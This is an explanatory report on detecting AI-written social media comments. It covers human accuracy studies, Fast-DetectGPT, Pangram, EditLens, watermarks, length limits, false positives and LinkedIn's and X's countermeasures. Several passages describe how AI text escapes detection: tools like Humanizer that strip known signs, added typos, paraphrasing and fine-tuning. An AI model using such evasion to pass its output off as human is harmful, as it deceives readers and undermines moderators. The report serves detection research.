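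Two of the reviewed studies are especially relevant to comments. In the larger, 565 people judged whether social media accounts were bots and did about as well as chance. In the other, only 21 people took part, and they identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be an AI and 52% if they didn't. In nearly every experiment in this field, researchers tell participants at some point to look for AI, but people reading a comment section usually get no such prompt.

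### Which cues help

People explaining why they think a text is AI-generated often mention polish, a neutral or relentlessly positive tone, a lack of typos, and stock phrases. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) compared such cues with actual authorship, using 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. The AI texts came from models older than ChatGPT. The 4,600 participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time in the main experiments, and their mistakes followed a pattern.

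Readers underused repetition as a clue. The odds that AI had written a profile were 47% higher if it was repetitive, but the odds that readers thought so were only 8% higher. Long words and unusual word pairs made readers suspect AI, although both were more common in human writing. First-person language and mentions of family made them think a person had written the profile, but neither indicated who had. The researchers then selected AI profiles with the features that people trust. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

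A lack of typos is one of the better supported signs of AI writing. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, separate reviewers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human-written profiles and 14.8% of the AI-generated ones, but participants tended to treat errors as a sign of AI. Typos also pointed to a human author in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with both GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, anyone running an automated account can ask the model to include a few mistakes, and many people write carefully or use autocorrect.

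A cue that helps people identify AI text can become less useful with newer models, as happened with length. In those experiments, GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones, and readers used this difference effectively to tell them apart. The difference was much smaller with GPT-5, which helps explain why people did worse.

There is some evidence that AI comments are too agreeable. When Cirulli and colleagues gave GPT-4 the history of a user who supported a community's presidential candidate, more than half of its comments supported the candidate. When the user opposed the candidate, fewer than 30% of GPT-4's comments did too. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large. Newer models may disagree more often.

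Participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' Collective Turing Test noticed something similar. Of the 58 who got at least 80% of their pairs right, about half mentioned tone in their explanations, especially a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and a fifth mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement. These 58 may not have been especially skilled, though. Each participant judged about six pairs, and if all 203 had the same 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 50 would get five or six right by luck.

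Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found in *When Detection Fails* that people expected AI-written tweets to be formal, neutral, grammatical and generic, with too many emojis and hashtags. Those expectations are less useful when an operator gives the model additional training (fine-tuning). Participants found the fine-tuned model's tweets harder to spot than the original model's.

### Why people's reasons contradict each other

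What readers take as a sign of AI writing also depends on what they expect in a given place. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) compared survey answers from 74 high school and university students in Vermont with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. The students thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while the editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic.

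Both groups were suspicious of writing that seemed out of place. People expect opinions from friends but not from an encyclopedia, so the same text will raise different suspicions in a comment section for a band's fans and in one for tax lawyers. Some students took mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took the absence of mistakes as one. More than 90% of the students were confident that they could tell at least sometimes. The study didn't check whether either group was right.

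The editors' reasons changed quickly. Between October 2024 and September 2026 they placed 11,882 tags, about half with an explanation. In December 2025 roughly 80% of the explanations cited a feature of the text, such as its vocabulary or structure. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and more than 80% cited an outside source. At first that source was usually Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing. Later it was more often a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text. Three very active editors placed most of the tags, but the same shift appears, somewhat later, without their tags.

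The change may only mean that editors got tired of explaining themselves. It could also be a sensible response to weak evidence, if the noticeboard records what other editors have already found about a page. Published lists of signs also help people hide their use of AI. Morgenstern and colleagues mention Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents that turns Wikipedia's list into instructions for removing those signs.

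### Practice and frequent chatbot users

People can learn to spot AI text more accurately if someone tells them when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65% of the time and became more accurate over the 17 pairs. The others were right 55% of the time.

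Without feedback, people tended to assume that a human had written the passage that was easier to read. They also did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below 50%. Feedback largely corrected this overconfidence. Jakesch and colleagues had found no such benefit from feedback, perhaps because their participants judged profiles one at a time, with no human text for comparison.

The best human results come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-generated. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. Five people who often used them for writing and editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only about 3% of the human ones, without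 training or feedback. Across 300 articles, including some the researchers had disguised, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

After one frequent user did almost perfectly, the researchers recruited four others with similar backgrounds, and all four did well on the same articles. Five people is a small group, but the researchers didn't select them as the top scorers from a large one.

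The frequent users knew which words and phrases models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy word. The frequent users also expected human writers to make more grammatical mistakes than AI, while the others expected the reverse. Unlike the frequent users, the others assumed that a neutral tone meant AI, which led them to mistake many human articles for AI.

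This knowledge has limits. One of the five relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and did worse with Claude, which used words this reader didn't associate with AI, flagging 80% of its articles and 30% of the human ones as AI. Another treated slang and contractions as signs of a person, and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which wrote more informally, and none of those that o1-pro had disguised. These errors didn't show in the majority vote because the five looked for different things, but someone scrolling through comments has to judge alone.

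Using chatbots often doesn't by itself make people good at spotting AI text. Milička and colleagues found that it made no difference to accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent users did better only when they were looking for GPT-5's answers. Both studies asked about chatbot use in general, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts had spent a lot of time generating and editing AI prose. Practice at detection may also matter. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models or had played more rounds were better at spotting the AI, though people who did well may also have been keener to continue.

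### From articles to comments

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and accuracy is probably lower on short comments because they contain fewer clues. Suppose a model uses a telltale phrase at random, once every 150 words on average. A 600-word article would have only a 2% chance of not containing the phrase, compared with 77% for a 40-word comment. Some of the experts' other clues, such as artificial-sounding quotations and formulaic conclusions, hardly occur in comments at all.

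A reader can recover some of this evidence by looking at the account's other comments, where the platform shows them. Fifteen 40-word comments contain as much text as the article. Polished prose may also stand out more among hurried replies full of slang than among professionally edited articles. But a polished comment may come from someone who had a chatbot correct their English.

Even if the experts kept their full accuracy, most of the replies they flagged would be human-written when AI replies are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 longer Reddit replies are AI-generated, in line with the estimates above. One expert with the average error rates would catch about 19 of the 20 AI replies and wrongly flag about 32 of the 980 human ones. An ordinary reader with the error rates from Joos and colleagues' experiment would catch about nine AI replies and wrongly flag about 216 human ones. If 25% of the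 replies were AI-generated, as may be the case on LinkedIn, only about one in ten of the expert's flags would be wrong.

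## How AI-text detectors work and why short comments are hard for them

A 40-word comment gives detection software, like a human reader, little evidence to work with. On passages of several hundred words, the best detectors now catch nearly all undisguised AI text and rarely flag human writing. On comments of one or two sentences, results range from little better than guessing to very good, depending largely on the method and on how closely the comments resemble the detector's training text.

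Detectors use one of three methods. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text's wording is. Trained classifiers learn to tell human text from AI text by using large numbers of examples of both. Watermark detectors check for a hidden pattern that an AI company added as its model wrote.

### Statistical detectors

A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token and then picking one. Software can estimate how probable the words in an existing comment were in the same way. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that models favour statistically likely words, while people choose words to fit what they mean.

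Probability alone would be misleading, because a comment about rare aquarium fish contains improbable words whoever wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT therefore compares the words in a comment with others that could have stood in the same places. A scoring model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it, and the software adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the comment's log-probability. The software then draws alternative tokens for every position from the model's predictions, leaving the preceding text unchanged. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 alternative log-probabilities, from which it calculates a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). The final score is:

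score = (log-probability of the comment − mean for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation for the alternatives

If a comment has a log-probability of −90 and the alternatives average −105 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is 15 ÷ 5, or 3. In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI passages typically scored around 3 and human ones around 0, so a sensible cut-off lies between the two.

A small, freely available model can score text in place of the model that wrote it. Using such a model, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of stories by ChatGPT while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. GPT-4's text was harder to detect, and catching 89% of it meant wrongly flagging nearly 10% of human text. The method also has trouble with human text that the scoring model has effectively memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, because every word is predictable.

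Ibrahim and Zaki measured the method's performance on Reddit by its AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was between 0.875 and 0.966, depending on which of four models wrote the AI posts. For comments, it was 0.794 with GPT-4o and 0.552 with GLM-5.2, a model released in 2026. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, did better on comments, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.698 for GLM-5.2.

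Shortness can't be the whole reason, because the researchers asked for comments of 120 to 300 words. The models replied to real posts, but the detector scored each reply without the post. It may therefore have rated words that followed naturally from the post as improbable, as it would in a human reply.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned to separate human from AI text. When the company Pangram built one, it first had to stop the network from learning the wrong distinction. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the AI examples were essays, the network could learn to recognise essays instead. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a solution called mirror prompting. For an 80-word, two-star review of a particular café, Pangram asks a language model for another two-star review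 of that café at about the same length. The remaining differences between the two reviews are more likely to come from how models write.

Most examples are too easy to teach the network much, so Pangram searches for hard ones. It trains a first version, runs it over a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and picks out those that the network wrongly flags as AI. It then generates an AI mirror of each, adds both texts to the training set and trains the network again. On documents kept out of training, this process cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%.

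The main categories in that pool were reviews, books and scientific papers, with no separate category for social media comments. The company's test set also left out AI texts under 50 words. A later version, described in *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), only accepts texts of at least 75 words.

Classifiers need retraining as new language models appear. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its detector in 2026, it acknowledged that the previous version had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Anyone who used the detector to measure AI comments in the weeks before the update would have counted too few.

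Companies no longer need a specialised classifier to get this accuracy on long documents. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, since a general chatbot did about as well as its product. The documents averaged 751 words, far more than most comments.

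### Comments that AI only edited

A yes-or-no verdict suits a comment copied from a chatbot, but not one that a person wrote before asking a chatbot to correct the grammar. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. In one, a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, so a detector could in principle mark the boundary. In the other, a model rewords what a person wrote, so every sentence combines a human idea with machine wording.

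EditLens, the basis of Pangram's detectors since version 3.0, addresses the second kind. Its developers had language models edit human texts using 303 instructions, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They measured how much each edited text differed from the original, for example by counting how many of its phrases still had a close match in the original. They then trained a network to estimate that difference from the edited text alone, since a moderator never sees the original.

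EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of a test set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. It was right 94.0% of the time when it only had to separate human text from text with any AI involvement, compared with 80.7% for the older Pangram classifier and 69.1% for Fast-DetectGPT. Several of the EditLens researchers worked for Pangram, and the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for AI editing, and its totals for whole texts agree closely with those of EditLens.

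Some apparent errors on edited text are disagreements about what counts as AI writing. In their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in the lightest case the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. The best model they tested recognised 81% of the human texts that AI had reworded or polished. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. According to The Decoder, it classes spelling corrections, grammar fixes and translations as "light" assistance. That is reasonable for comments, but readers may not consider translation light, since it replaces every word.

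AI editing leaves traces in word choice. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. But as the title suggests, general measures of style are less consistent for AI editing than for AI writing, and a short comment may contain none of the words that AI editors favour.

### Watermarks

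A watermark makes it possible to detect AI text without guessing from style. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which works as the model picks each token. The software uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to give every candidate token a set of random-looking scores of 0 or 1. It then draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again in further rounds, each with its own scores, until one token is left.

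The sentence reads normally because the model might have chosen any of the candidates anyway. To check a comment, someone with the key recalculates its tokens' scores, which average about one half in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. Suppose that 60% of tokens score 1 in watermarked text, compared with 50% in other text, and that each token counts once. A 50-token comment would then have about 30 such tokens instead of 25, which is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. A 500-token text would have about 300 instead of 250, or 4.5 standard deviations above chance. The pattern is also weaker when the model has little choice of words, as in "Happy birthday!"

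Watermarking requires the provider's cooperation, because only whoever runs the model can add the watermark and only someone with the key can check it. An operator can download an open model and run it without one. Emi and Spero considered watermarking impractical for this reason in 2024, and although they were selling an alternative, the difficulty is real. A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the text, but a comment without one could come from a person or from any model that doesn't add watermarks.

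### Why length matters so much

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every detector that judges only the text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. For any set of texts, such as all comments containing the word "crucial", the share of AI texts that fall in the set may differ from the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.2, even an ideal detector can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection must get harder as models write more like people.

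Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that, unless the two sources are identical, enough text from one of them will bring the total variation distance (TV) arbitrarily close to 1, because evidence accumulates. The formula still holds, but the limit it sets on detection rises. Janga and Zhan point out in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) that this reply counts whole texts from the same source. The tokens within one comment can accumulate evidence in a similar way if each adds some.

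A simplified example shows how slowly this happens. Suppose a detector gives each token a score, the scores are independent, and AI tokens score 0.1 standard deviations higher than human ones on average. Over n tokens, the average difference between the AI and human totals grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n, so the separation is 0.1√n standard deviations. If the totals are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(0.1√n ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

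| Tokens | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC | AI comments caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% |

At 30 tokens, or a little over 20 words, TV is about 0.22, so no detector could exceed an AUROC of 0.69. At 400 tokens, TV is about 0.68 and the ceiling rises to 0.95. Both sides of the argument were therefore right, but for texts of different lengths. Real tokens are not independent, and neighbouring words often repeat the same evidence, so a real detector with the same advantage per token would need more tokens. A better detector gets more out of each token and needs fewer; doubling the separation per token cuts the required length to a quarter.

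A cut-off chosen on long passages can also misclassify many short ones. Scores averaged over fewer words vary more, so more human comments exceed the cut-off by chance. Janga and Zhan calculate that a cut-off with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens would wrongly flag 12% of human texts at 50 tokens, if the average human score stays the same. They found that Binoculars, with a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human passages, flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens. A simpler detector based only on log-probability flagged 1%, because short human passages scored lower on average, but it also missed nearly all the AI text.

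Setting a separate cut-off for each text length remedies the false positives. With the false-positive rate held near 5%, Binoculars caught 11% of AI passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return "not enough text" when it would catch too few AI passages at a given length. If the minimum were 80%, all three detectors they tested would have had to return that answer at every length up to 200 tokens. Their tests used encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with AI text from two fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not apply to comments.

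### Tests on short social media text

Trained classifiers can do much better than this on short text if they were trained on similar text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested two detectors on academic writing cut to fixed lengths, training them separately for each length. Their AUROCs were 0.966 and 0.982 at 125 characters (about 20 words), and about 0.85 at 25 characters. A platform operator wouldn't have training data that matches so closely, because comments cover every subject and come from models that the detector's developers may never have seen.

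*When Detection Fails* compares detectors on equal numbers of human and AI tweets. When GPT-4o wrote a tweet from a description of a topic and an opinion, a classifier trained on similar tweets was right 99.9% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector without that training, was right 94.5% of the time, and Binoculars 57%. GPT-4o's tweets were unusually easy to spot because they were longer than the human ones and had far more emojis. When GPT-4o paraphrased a real person's tweet instead, GPTZero's accuracy dropped to 69%. Rewriting AI text also generally makes it harder to detect.

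More text helped even within this narrow range. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best detector's AUROC was about 7.5% higher on messages of more than 150 characters than on those of 50. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the human texts a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

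The University of Chicago study *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports the most favourable results for commercial detectors. It paired human texts, including résumés, with versions written by four language models. Pangram made almost no errors on longer passages, and its error rates rose only slightly on short ones. The Decoder reports that on texts under 50 words, Pangram was the most reliable detector, GPTZero made more errors overall, and Originality.ai often gave no answer. Giving no answer may be the most sensible response to a ten-word comment, but it is of little use to a moderator who has thousands to check.

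These findings are compatible with the mathematics, because a well-trained classifier may get much more than 0.1 standard deviations from each token. But they don't establish that Pangram works equally well on Reddit or YouTube comments, which contain slang, fragments and quotations from other users. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which used Pangram, says that it performs best on texts of more than 100 words written in complete sentences.

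### Few false alarms, or many

If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 comments, a detector that catches 90% of AI comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would flag 180 AI comments and 98 human ones. About a third of the flagged comments would therefore come from people. If the detector still caught 90% of AI comments but wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 human ones, it would flag the same 180 AI comments and about one human comment.

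Moving the first detector's cut-off doesn't make it as good as the second, because a stricter cut-off also misses more AI comments. In the simplified example with 400 tokens, the detector caught 37% of AI comments at a false positive rate of 1%, but it would catch only 4% at a rate of one in 10,000. To improve, it has to separate human and AI text better, which Pangram's search for hard examples was meant to achieve. Binoculars is a weaker detector at 50 tokens, and with Janga and Zhan's error rates it would flag about 43 of the 200 AI comments and 490 human ones.

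Pangram says that its version 4 makes one false accusation per 24,000 human documents and catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Those figures come from the company's own benchmarks, but outside evidence also suggests that false accusations are rare for long texts. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before ChatGPT, and it flagged two, or about one in 10,000.

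Smaller tests can't confirm a false positive rate that low. The research group Epoch AI gave the June 2026 versions of three detectors 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that models had written from a basic prompt. But a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 independent ones. Among the 9,800 human comments in the example, that rate would produce 59 false accusations. A test using old Reddit replies would therefore need tens of thousands of short replies.

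Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

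### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several detectors often flagged English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. Fast-DetectGPT may reduce the problem by comparing text with alternatives, but Bao and colleagues, who developed it, warn that it could have the same bias.

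Pangram did far better in its own tests. Emi and Spero report no false positives on the 91 essays from the 2023 study, while GPTZero flagged 7.7% of them. Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by university students in Asia. The company had included 165,000 texts by English learners in its training pool, though not the 91 essays. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) says that version 3.3 further reduced false positives for non-native writers.

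These results show that the bias isn't inevitable, but they come from the company and are based on language-exam essays, which differ a lot from two lines under a video. Independent tests add little evidence about this bias. Epoch AI used passages by well-known writers, and Janga and Zhan did not test non-native writing. The latter did find that a single cut-off for 50-token passages wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia text but under 1% of news, so an acceptable average can hide a high false-positive rate for one group.

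A detector may also correctly flag comments by non-native speakers who had a chatbot fix their grammar, and these writers may then lose comments whose content was entirely their own.

### Authorship, accounts and sincerity

Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't show whether a person or a program runs an account. In the heat-pump thread, the member who pasted in a chatbot's answer and the software that promoted the thermostat could have posted the same paragraph, and a detector would have to give both the same score. Evidence of automation has to come from elsewhere, such as the timing of an account's posts.

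Text can sometimes reveal which account posted it, as well as whether AI was involved. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind a recent Reddit comment from the wording alone in 31% of cases. The figure was 69% for comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. This works because the model has probably seen the person's earlier writing. A new account has no such history, and a correct username doesn't show who controls the account today.

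Detectors are even less able to tell whether a comment is sincere. A detector would pass the paid recommendations that Belogubov's writers type by hand, and it might flag the neighbour's sincere account of two winters with a heat pump.

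## How platforms find, demote and remove automated comments

A platform can examine an account's activity as well as the text of a comment, which is all an outside detector has. In the heat-pump thread, the platform might find that the account recommending a thermostat had posted similar advice under 300 other questions that day, each time within seconds and from the same computer as 40 other accounts.

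In 2026, LinkedIn mainly reduced the reach of comments it considered worthless. X mainly suspended accounts and closed off ways of automating replies, and Reddit removed spam with filters that partly rely on language models. All three companies reported progress, but outsiders can't check their figures, which rarely show how many mistakes the companies made.

### Signals that only the platform has

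In 2021, a fault at Reddit exposed some of the signals behind its spam removals. Moderators could normally see only that a removal was automatic, but for about an hour one volunteer's app displayed the filter's notes. lyra's *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (2026) reproduces one about a comment from an account just under an hour and a half old. The note listed the account's karma (Reddit's running total of votes) as −1, along with four reports, a spam score of 0.73, the internet and email providers, the browser and its language settings, and what looks like a fingerprint of how the browser had set up its encrypted connection. Such a fingerprint can expose software that poses as an ordinary browser but connects differently. The note doesn't show how much weight Reddit gave each item, and the company has since updated its filters.

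Posting speed is another clue that an account is automated. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs a minute to write a 40-word comment, even without reading the post, so an account that publishes 200 such comments in an hour isn't typing them. LinkedIn's classifiers analyze the wording of comments along with the pattern and volume of posting, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*.

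Software that posts through a platform's API identifies itself with credentials the platform issued. The platform can therefore tell which app sent a comment and can cut off that app, along with every account that depends on it. Software that controls a browser doesn't need these credentials, so the platform has to infer automation from things like speed and connection details.

Links between accounts can reveal an operation whose individual comments look harmless. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* describes a system at a large video platform that looks for clusters of related accounts, checks how much of their content appears synthetic, and then shuts down whole clusters. The paper argues that judging content alone fails against coordinated operators because they can produce endless variations. Researchers similarly started with a few careless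 fox8 accounts and used shared websites to find the rest of that botnet.

Finally, readers report comments. They may notice things that software misses, such as a reply that just repeats the post. But most people are bad at telling AI text from human writing, and some will report a comment because they dislike its author.

Platforms can flag automated comments more accurately by combining weak signals. Suppose automated accounts post 200 of 10,000 comments, and a text detector flags 40% of these and 4% of the human ones. It would flag 80 automated comments and 392 human ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Suppose also that 30% of the automated comments and 0.1% of the human ones come from accounts that reply more than 50 times an hour. If the two signals are independent and the platform flags only comments that meet both conditions, it would flag about 24 automated comments and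 0.4 human ones, and 98% of its flags would be correct.

But that filter would miss 176 of the 200 automated comments, and operators can slow their accounts down once they suspect a speed limit. It would also miss most people who paste in a chatbot's answers a few times a day, because their accounts behave like anyone else's. For the same reason, it wouldn't wrongly flag people who use a chatbot only to fix their grammar.

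### What to do about a suspicious comment

A company can block a comment before it appears, suspend the account, or leave the comment up and show it to fewer people. How sure the company needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it considers a wrongful suspension 99 times as bad as leaving a bot active, it should suspend an account only when it is at least 99% sure the account is a bot. If it considers wrongly demoting a comment no worse than leaving a worthless one at the top of a thread, it can demote a comment when it is more than 50% sure.

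Demotion suits uncertain cases, but the author of a wrongly demoted comment may never find out. A suspended user usually notices and can ask for a review. Some penalties are meant to go unnoticed. One of lyra's screenshots mentions a "shadowban", which hides a user's comments from others without telling the user.

A company can also try to make automated comments unprofitable, which doesn't require identifying them. But the money often comes from outside the platform. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that the link-sharing site Digg attracted spammers within hours of launching a test version because links from it still counted in Google's rankings. Digg couldn't change how Google ranks websites. In March 2026 it closed its app and laid off staff, saying it had underestimated how many bots would come and how sophisticated they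 would be.

### LinkedIn reduces the reach of generic comments

LinkedIn's terms already banned tools that comment automatically, but people kept using them. A comment makes its author more visible, and many comments can lead LinkedIn's ranking system to treat a post as popular, so automated comments can affect which posts people see.

In spring 2026 LinkedIn announced measures against generic posts and comments, and against the tools that produce them in bulk. It trained its classifiers on thousands of posts that editors had labelled as generic or original, usually with several people judging each one. Posts classified as generic stay online but often reach only the author's direct contacts. The Next Web reports that LinkedIn also looks for formulaic constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y".

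LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. It gave no false positive rate, so the figure is little help in judging the harm to other users. If 3,000 of 10,000 posts were generic, 70 of the other 7,000 would lose reach at a false positive rate of 1%, and 700 would at a rate of 10%.

The editors were judging originality, so the 94% also doesn't measure how well LinkedIn recognises AI text. A person's comment saying "Great insights, thanks for sharing!" could be demoted, while an AI-generated comment full of unusual detail could pass. Judging originality seems reasonable for a company that allows AI help with writing, and it avoids the question of how much editing makes a text AI-generated. But it means a fall in what LinkedIn calls slop isn't necessarily a fall in AI-generated comments.

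On July 30 LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. According to SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026), the company planned to extend the option to comments and train its classifiers on the reports. At the same time, it withdrew its own "enhance your post" tool. LinkedIn had helped to create the problem, since its writing assistant had drafted posts and suggested comments, as The Next Web notes.

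LinkedIn also blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments every day, according to its head of product, Hari Srinivasan, who said it had prevented "billions of other automation attempts" in about two months. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls these billions of comment attempts, but in the statement the article quotes, Srinivasan counted them separately from comments. Neither figure shows how many attempts succeeded. A rise in blocked attempts could come from better detection, more spam or a single program retrying every few seconds.

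### Forty per cent fewer views

In August, Srinivasan reported that more than a million people had clicked the slop button in its first two weeks, and that views of what LinkedIn classed as AI slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier. A million people is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users.

TechCentral.ie attributed the fall in views to the button, but TechSpot reports that Srinivasan credited both user reports and changes to LinkedIn's detection systems. Both happened in the same weeks, so the total doesn't show how much the button contributed. TechSpot also notes that LinkedIn hadn't said whether the amount of AI-generated content was falling. Demotion could reduce views of this content even while people post more of it.

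The larger problem is that LinkedIn's classifiers determine what counts as slop in the first place:

recorded slop views = actual slop views × share that the classifier recognises

Suppose members view slop 10 million times a day and the classifier detects 80% of it, giving 8 million recorded views. If spammers change their style and the classifier then detects only 48%, recorded views fall by 40% to 4.8 million, although members see as much slop as before. A better classifier raises the recorded figure and can hide a real improvement. LinkedIn was updating its classifiers at the time, and Srinivasan had said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes". The comparison would be more reliable if the same people judged random samples of viewed comments from before and after.

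TechRadar asked in a headline why its writer's feed was still full of slop. One feed is weak evidence, but the complaint is consistent with LinkedIn's figure, since a 40% fall in views would still leave 60%.

### LinkedIn's comment classifiers of November 2026

LinkedIn introduced its most specific measure against AI comments in November. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, reports that new classifiers assess how relevant each comment is and rank suspected AI comments as less valuable. Members see fewer of these comments because LinkedIn's default sort order is "most relevant". The company also changed its notifications to alert authors mainly to comments they are likely to care about.

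Not notifying a post's author about a comment may matter as much as ranking the comment lower. Many reply tools add a question to their comments, and an author who is never notified is less likely to answer, so the operator gains less from the comment.

In testing, views of slop comments fell by more than 20%, and Srinivasan said that all members would soon get the new system. If LinkedIn compared members who had the new ranking with similar members who didn't, this would be better evidence than the August figure, because one classifier could have measured both groups. Even so, a reduction of just over 20% would leave nearly four-fifths of the views in place, which is a modest result for a default ranking that LinkedIn controls completely. LinkedIn may have been cautious about demoting sincere comments, or many posts may have so few comments that even the lowest-ranked one is on the screen.

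### X cuts off paid posting and automated replies

In January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the platform had revoked API access for "InfoFi" apps, which reward people for posting. He blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop and reply spam", as quoted in Protos' *Nikita Bier causes collapse of crypto InfoFi*. The best-known of these services, Kaito, gave people points called "yaps" for posts about cryptocurrency. It lost 20% of its market value on the news and said it would replace the points programme with something closer to traditional marketing. Cookie DAO, another InfoFi project, planned to end a similar product.

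The ban clearly hurt the companies it targeted. It is less clear how much reply spam it prevented, because people who had been earning points could look for another sponsor. The accounts that X removed in July were mostly run by people hoping for paid promotion offers from AI companies, and that income doesn't depend on access to X's API.

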